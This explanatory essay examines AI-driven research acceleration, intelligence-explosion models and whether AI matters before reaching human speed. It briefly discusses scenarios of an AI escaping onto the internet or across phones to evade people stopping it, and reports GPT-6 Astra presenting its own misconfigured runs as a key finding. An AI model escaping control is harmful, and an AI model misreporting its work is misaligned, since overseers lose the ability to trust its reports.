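The model replaces the common assumption that enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates AI's **capability**, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its **efficiency**, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

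In the long run, the pace of research is set by whichever improves more slowly, AI's efficiency or its capability. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for the tasks it can already do, but progress has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power.

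Even with unlimited AI labor, the tasks left to people put a ceiling on research:

maximum research = research by people alone × (1 − automated share)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. If σ is 0, it can't make up for it at all, and automating 90% of tasks allows at most ten times as much research, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times as much. The bottleneck argument therefore depends heavily on σ, but researchers have measured it so poorly that Tadepalli tries values from 0 to 0.83.

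An explosion requires each margin to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of discoveries. For efficiency, the test is whether doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles what AI can do with the same chips. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured as natural logarithms, is:

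0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

This is barely above the required 1. The ratio for capability is higher, at about 3.5. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He includes only the 46% of the growth that he attributes to better software, because growth in computing power doesn't count.

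Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence, and both margins passed the test in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the slower margin in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

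The model covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI thinking, not the computing power needed for experiments and training. A shortage of computing power for either could stop an explosion that passes both tests. The model also treats one copy running at ten times normal speed as equivalent to ten copies running at normal speed, so it doesn't show how much serial speed matters.

### When acceleration sustains itself or fades

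Cunningham and colleagues turn the question into a test that a company could run on its own staff. Better AI makes researchers more productive, their research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × research gained per point of AI capability × capability points gained from better algorithms > 1

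They estimate the return to research at about 1 and the last quantity at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

The available figures fall short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the gain per point is probably rising.

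An acceleration that passes the test can still fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing needs to almost nothing, the total falls by at most half. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" in which AI rapidly makes one kind of improvement, then progress slows until another kind becomes possible.

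Such a spurt might also have little effect on most of the economy. AI could become much better at tasks with clear scores, including improving its own algorithms, without getting better at work that is hard to judge.

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They use estimates from three areas of AI research, which suggest that doubling research effort leads to 1.2 to 1.9 doublings in software quality. If that number is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Starting from the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, they calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. But in two of the three areas, the uncertainty range extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

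### How long one generation takes

Ord points out that an AI system has to finish improving its successor before the successor can start on the next one, a limit that these calculations often leave out. The time for one round, which Ord calls the generation time, can be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a new training run and decades for a new way of making chips.

In a simplified version of Solomonoff's argument, computing speed first doubles in two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

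2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but speed then doubles every three months. That is 16-fold growth a year, but it never reaches infinity. Ord proves that growth in such a loop can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds become shorter without limit, however large the improvement in each round. He thinks this is highly unlikely, and expects progress to speed up, settle at a rapid machine-driven pace and eventually level off.

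Generation time also raises a problem for the year-and-a-half estimate. By the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality doubles in about 15 days, but a large training run can take three months. One run might combine several doublings' worth of improvements, but none of them would help AI researchers until the run finished. To keep up that pace, developers would have to improve existing models without long training runs or make those runs much shorter. Chan and colleagues describe both as possible but don't know how far either could go.

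Real time matters most to the argument here because faster copies of the AI shorten the time a series of research rounds takes, and extra copies don't. Greater speed keeps shortening it until training and experiments take up most of each round.

### How much AI speeds up research so far

Early measurements of research uplift, the factor by which AI raises a group's output or pace, were discouraging. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterward they believed it had made them 20% faster.

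Later figures are much higher, but many are self-assessments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times when the company surveyed them on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected organizations in April 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure "very likely" too high. The 2025 trial shows that even experts can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. People may also count work they would not have bothered to do without AI. A speedup on the tasks they give to AI also doesn't apply to the rest of their job. If AI makes half of a researcher's work four times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the whole job becomes only 1.6 times as fast.

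Even an accurate figure for how much AI raises staff productivity would not settle how much it speeds up AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall progress would double if AI made staff work about five times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would require about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly 40-fold. A true fourfold uplift would therefore already have nearly doubled the pace of progress by Redwood Research's guess, but would have had much less effect by Anthropic's estimate.

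Records of what staff produce don't rely on memory, but they are also an imperfect measure of progress. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software and that engineers delivered about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. That doesn't mean they made eight times as much progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering from research, and the amount of code mainly measures engineering.

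A better sign is how much of the work AI completes alone. According to Chan and colleagues, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad human oversight by August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI is also getting better at choosing what to do. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

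AI models have been improving faster, as they should if AI were speeding up AI research a great deal. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so that new method may explain it better than help from AI.

A jump in 2026 is harder to interpret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at Anthropic's own scores on the index around the release of Mythos Preview. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher figure relies on a two-month period and one unusually good model. METR independently assessed the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, and its results led to the revised forecasts described earlier.

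### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is likely. In a 2016 survey, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Few of the systems that now do AI research existed in any form at the time.

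In a METR pilot study from August 2025, forecasters considered a narrower question, whether AI's effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective computing power combines the number of chips with improvements in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report a median probability of 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

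Company insiders tend to expect more. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That would complete one round of Good's loop, but the round could take months, and the next could bring a smaller improvement.

### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics is the clearest case of research limited mainly by thought. It needs no laboratory, and computers can check many of the results. In 2026 AI settled several problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades:

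- **May.** An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.
- **July.** A counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify.
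- **October.** OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly better approximate solutions to many optimization problems are out of practical reach. It came with a version that a computer could check, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*.
- **December.** Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that computers have checked this proof too.

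These results show that AI can make major discoveries in a field where it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Computer checking also removes some of the delay after a discovery, which could otherwise last as long as experts take to read the proof. The results don't give a speed ratio between AI and people, since nobody can say how long people would have needed.

Clinical trials limit how much AI could speed up drug development. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI designs it instantly, the project takes eight years instead of ten, a speedup of 1.25 times. AI might design better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, but each trial still has to run long enough to show whether patients improve. Institutions can also add delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American meeting on authorizing Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place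 almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The rules required at least 15 days' public notice.

AI can do some biological research without a laboratory. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and the paper estimates that experiments would have taken about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But AlphaFold could learn to do this only because biologists had already determined many structures by experiment. Its predictions also leave out details that matter for drugs, which experiments still reveal.

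Mathematicians disagree about how much the AI proofs have advanced their field. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

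If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, then understanding a proof is part of the research, and a faster machine shortens only the time it takes to find the proof. AI might help by explaining its proofs well, as Solomonoff hoped intelligent machines would explain new technologies. He also warned that a person might take years to understand one major invention of the past century, and that AI might produce a century's worth of such inventions in a year.

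## Whether the consequences stay limited until AI runs in real time

The other half of the threshold thesis is that AI changes little while it works more slowly than people. Carmack made his remark about a slow AGI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, after Fridman asked why he didn't expect a "fast takeoff", in which AI advances too suddenly for anyone to react.

Carmack's main reason was that he thought the first human-level AGI would need thousands of GPUs, and data centers take years to build. He mentioned one whose builders wired the network wrongly and spent a month redoing it. The program might be only tens of thousands of lines long and fit on a thumb drive, but a thief would need the right data center to run it and a way to educate it. Carmack also dismissed stories in which an AI escapes and takes over the internet in an instant, because even a perfect hacker can open only a limited number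 of connections per second.

Fridman then asked whether an AI could spread across billions of phones instead. Carmack answered that adding up the phones' processing power is the easy part, and that mobile connections might leave an AGI on a million phones running at a thousandth of the speed. He said the result "wouldn't be a real time AGI" and that he was not worried about it.

His guess about the speed is reasonable. The model with 70 billion weights in the earlier hardware example takes about 11 milliseconds to produce each token, including about 320 exchanges between chips. If each exchange took 30 milliseconds over a mobile network, a token would take 9.6 seconds, or about 865 times as long.

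Carmack was talking about one danger, and he expected narrower AI systems to create "trillions of dollars of value" without any AGI. Turning his remark into a general claim that slow AI has limited effects takes three premises that he didn't spell out:

1. A slow system can't keep up with people, so its results come too late to matter.
2. It can't improve quickly, so people have years to prepare.
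3. Each result costs too much.

### What a thousandth of human speed means

At a speed ratio of 1/1000, an AI takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, to do an hour of human thinking. A task that takes a person 40 hours takes it 4.6 years. Running day and night, one copy does less than nine hours of human-equivalent work in a year.

A thousand copies together do as much work as one person who never sleeps, or about four full-time employees. They can't finish the 40-hour task any sooner than one copy could if each step depends on the one before. If each copy needs a million phones, a thousand copies need a billion.

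The ratio depends on how fast the data center version runs. Carmack assumed that it would work at about human speed, but Claude Fable 5.2 writes at 12 times the human rate of thought. A version a thousand times slower would run at about 1/80 of human speed, so an hour's thought would take 3.4 days and a 40-hour task would take four and a half months. As the data center version gets faster, the slow version does too, provided that the slow connections still slow it down by the same factor.

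### When a slow answer is worth waiting for

The first premise holds wherever there is a deadline or a competitor. If a person needs 10 seconds to answer a question in a meeting, a system running at 1/1000 of human speed needs 2.8 hours, which is too late for the answer to be used in the meeting.

Computer security provides examples on both sides. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying repairs to the browser's code that had not yet reached users. Such an attack is most useful before users install the repair. If building one takes an expert eight hours, a system at 1/1000 of human speed would need 11 months and would probably be too late. But if nobody else has noticed the flaw, an attack that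 takes 11 months to build could still work.

People already wait a long time for some AI computations. When Google DeepMind's systems spent three days on a Mathematical Olympiad problem in 2024, their speed ratio was at most 1/16, but the result still showed that AI could solve problems of that difficulty. Developers wait even longer for training runs, because the finished model is worth the delay.

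The AI proofs of 2026 would be a better test, but their run times do not seem to be public. Suppose a model at full speed took one day to settle the invariant subspace problem. At a thousandth of that speed, it would have taken 2.7 years, which is short for a question that had been open for decades. If the model took a month at full speed, the slow version would need 82 years, and someone else would probably settle the problem first. So a very slow system can still make discoveries, but mainly ones that need a rare idea rather than a long chain of work.

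A long job can also speed up while it runs. The output speed of leading models has roughly doubled each year since 2023. If that continued, and an operator kept moving a half-finished job onto the latest hardware and software, a job due to take 4.6 years would finish in about 2.1.

### Work that copies can share

The 4.6-year figure applies only to a task that one copy has to do in order. The 40 hours could instead consist of 2,400 separate one-minute checks, such as looking for a particular clause in 2,400 contracts. If 2,400 copies do one check each, they finish in 1,000 minutes, or less than 17 hours. A person working eight hours a day would need five days.

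With enough copies, even very slow AI could do a great deal of such work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon run at once if they used cheap models. At 1/1000 of human speed, 2 billion agents would do the work of 2 million people working around the clock, or almost 9 million full-time employees. Real agents are far faster than that, though they can't do everything an employee can.

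So slow AI systems can keep up with people on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, but not on work with a deadline whose steps must be done in order.

### Cost without speed, and speed without cost

Slow AI is expensive per result only if running it slowly costs nearly as much per hour as running it fast. That is true of Carmack's phones, but an operator can also accept a lower speed in order to use less hardware.

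For example, a model that takes up 140 GB doesn't fit in the 80 GB of memory on one H100 chip. An operator could keep its weights in ordinary computer memory and load them into the chip again for every token. Over a connection that carries 30 GB per second, each token would take 4.7 seconds, about 1/40 of the human rate of thought. But if the chip served 200 short requests during each load, it would produce about 43 tokens per second, roughly the combined rate of five people thinking. At $2 an hour for the chip, an hour of human-equivalent thought would cost about 40 cents. The model would run much faster and more cheaply on enough chips to hold it, but even this slow setup would cost far less than a person's wages.

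High cost can also limit a fast system. In 2021 OpenAI charged about 6 cents for 750 words from GPT-3. If a model a thousand times larger had cost a thousand times as much, the same text would have cost $60, comparable to the price of a good human writer, no matter how quickly the model wrote it. Cost still limits the leading models. Fable 5.2 writes far faster than a person, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that its price is already too high to justify for many tasks.

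High prices tend not to last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a programming job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. If a slow AGI cost $1,000 per human-equivalent hour, the price would fall below $25 after 1.6 to 2.3 years. The decline could slow, because a model may need some minimum size to work well as a general agent. The estimate may also overstate the decline, since small models that learn from large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other use.

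### Whether a slow system would stay slow

A system running at 1/1000 of human speed could hardly do its own research, but it wouldn't need to, because the people who built it would be working at normal speed with other AI tools.

Once a large, slow model can produce good examples of reasoning, developers can train a smaller, faster one to imitate them. They can also train a model to reason in fewer steps. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. If both wrote at the same speed, one token after another, GPT-5.2 would finish in less than an eighth of the time. If improvement continued at that rate, a thousandfold speedup would take a little over two years. One test can't establish such a trend, but the example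 shows that developers can make a task much faster without faster chips.

Carmack's point about data centers has weakened for a different reason. Each data center still takes a long time to build, but companies have already built many before anyone has an AGI to run in them. The AI computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip supplier Broadcom shipped processors equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Carmack guessed that thousands of GPUs could run 128 copies of an AGI. If "thousands" means 5,000 H100s, that quarter's shipments could run about 51,000 copies.

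Existing AI chips are busy with other work, and an AGI might need a different kind of hardware. But if it ran on ordinary AI chips, its owner could rent or reassign existing ones much faster than it could build a data center. The AGI's slowness would then give people time to prepare only until developers sped it up.

### What limited AI after it reached human speed

Leading models have matched Steinhardt's rate for human thought since 2023. If slowness had been the main obstacle, large effects should have followed soon afterward.

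Stewart reports that the share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They say this is because AI's work often isn't quite good enough to use.

Staff at Epoch AI tested this on their own jobs. Their colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand over some of his work to AI, and it failed every task. In a larger test in October 2026, they gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had to gather background information and use software, as an employee would. Graders then checked the results against a list of requirements for human work.

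The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that the models could replace 65% of an employee's work. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

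GPT-6 Astra would have made one of the mistakes even at ten times the speed. In a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

In November, Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six met the standard for an employee.

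Reliability can matter more than speed. Suppose a report takes a person eight hours. An AI drafts it in 30 minutes, and the person then spends two hours checking the draft and three hours fixing it, so the report takes 5.5 hours. An AI that drafted it instantly would save another half hour. One that still took 30 minutes but made no mistakes would save three hours, or five if people came to trust it enough to skip the check.

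Paid freelance work gives similar results. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard that a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare the finished work with a professional's, so an agent gets no credit for finishing early. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. According to a commenter on *We tried to automate Epoch*, 45.6% of the failures were of poor quality and another 35.7% were incomplete or in an unusable format.

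In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents showed the same weakness when they tried to invent a new training method. They achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a method that people had devised. The business professor Ethan Mollick is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, in the sense of an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

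Slowness held AI back in some kinds of work, including live conversation, robotics and operating a computer through its screen. For most office work, though, the evidence suggests that unreliability was the bigger obstacle. An unreliable system also can't work alone for long, because a person has to keep checking it at human speed.

### Whether organizations set the pace

Even reliable AI may spread slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects on society depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, widespread use comes decades after an invention.

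Kapoor and colleagues don't think such delays are fixed. For clinical trials, they want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. In these cases, better technology alone doesn't bring wider use.

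The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles itself. Companies can already overcome many of them by hiring experts to redesign procedures, train staff, reassure customers and deal with regulators. Such experts are scarce and expensive, but an AGI could supply as many as anyone wanted. Once one copy had learned how to fit into a hospital's billing department, it could share what it had learned with thousands of copies doing the same elsewhere. Companies that used them would gain an advantage, and their competitors would have to follow.

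This argument is strong where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labor, as when connecting AI to a company's old software. It is weaker where the obstacle is a waiting period, as in clinical trials, or a conflict of interests. Opponents can also use AI, for instance to show that a company is breaking the rules. An AI also can't easily argue people out of distrusting it.

Epoch AI's experience suggests that both sides are partly right. Hong and colleagues left a basic chart-making task out of their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch AI already uses AI for part of its everyday chart-making. This small organization, which is eager to use AI, adopted it soon after its work was good enough. The delay is much longer for self-driving cars, which also need acceptance from legislators, insurers and the public.

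The opposing view also depends partly on AI running in real time. Selling, negotiating and training staff all involve conversation. A salesperson who takes nearly three hours to answer a simple question won't persuade many customers, so a slow AGI would have trouble removing the obstacles to its own use. It could still write manuals, plans and software for people to use, as long as the work could wait or be divided.

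### Different thresholds for different work

The table compares how long several kinds of work take at different speeds. A late result can still be valuable in some of them.

| Work | Person | AI at 1/10 of human speed | AI at 1/1000 | Value of a late result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a meeting | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Little or none |
| Attack on a flaw that users will soon repair | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 11 months | Falls as users install the repair |
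| Report written in 40 dependent one-hour steps | 40 hours | 17 days | 4.6 years | Depends on the reader |
| 2,400 separate one-minute checks, with 2,400 copies | 40 hours | 10 minutes | 17 hours | Not late for most uses |
| Proof of an old conjecture, after 2,000 hours of thought | 1 year | 2.3 years | 228 years | High, if nobody else finds it first |

Speed has a sharp threshold only when a task has a deadline, and the deadline determines where the threshold is. In a meeting, a system that takes 100 seconds to answer is not much more useful than one that takes three hours, and cutting the time from two seconds to one helps only a little more. For proofs and long reports, usefulness rises gradually with speed. For checks that can be done independently, an operator can make up for slowness by running more copies, so the important limit is cost.

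Even for a single chain of work, human speed is not a special threshold. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a machine can run for all 8,760, so one copy running at about 0.23 times human speed gets through as much of a long project in a year as the employee does.

Carmack's original remark gave a good reason not to worry about an AGI spread across a million phones, which would be too slow to beat people who were trying to stop it. The broader claim that AI has little effect until it runs in real time is wrong for work that can wait or that many copies can share. It remains plausible for live conversation, physical control and direct competition. Experience since 2023 also shows that reaching human speed isn't enough to bring large effects, though that experience comes from systems that are fast and unreliable. Nobody has yet observed an AGI that does everything well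 but slowly.
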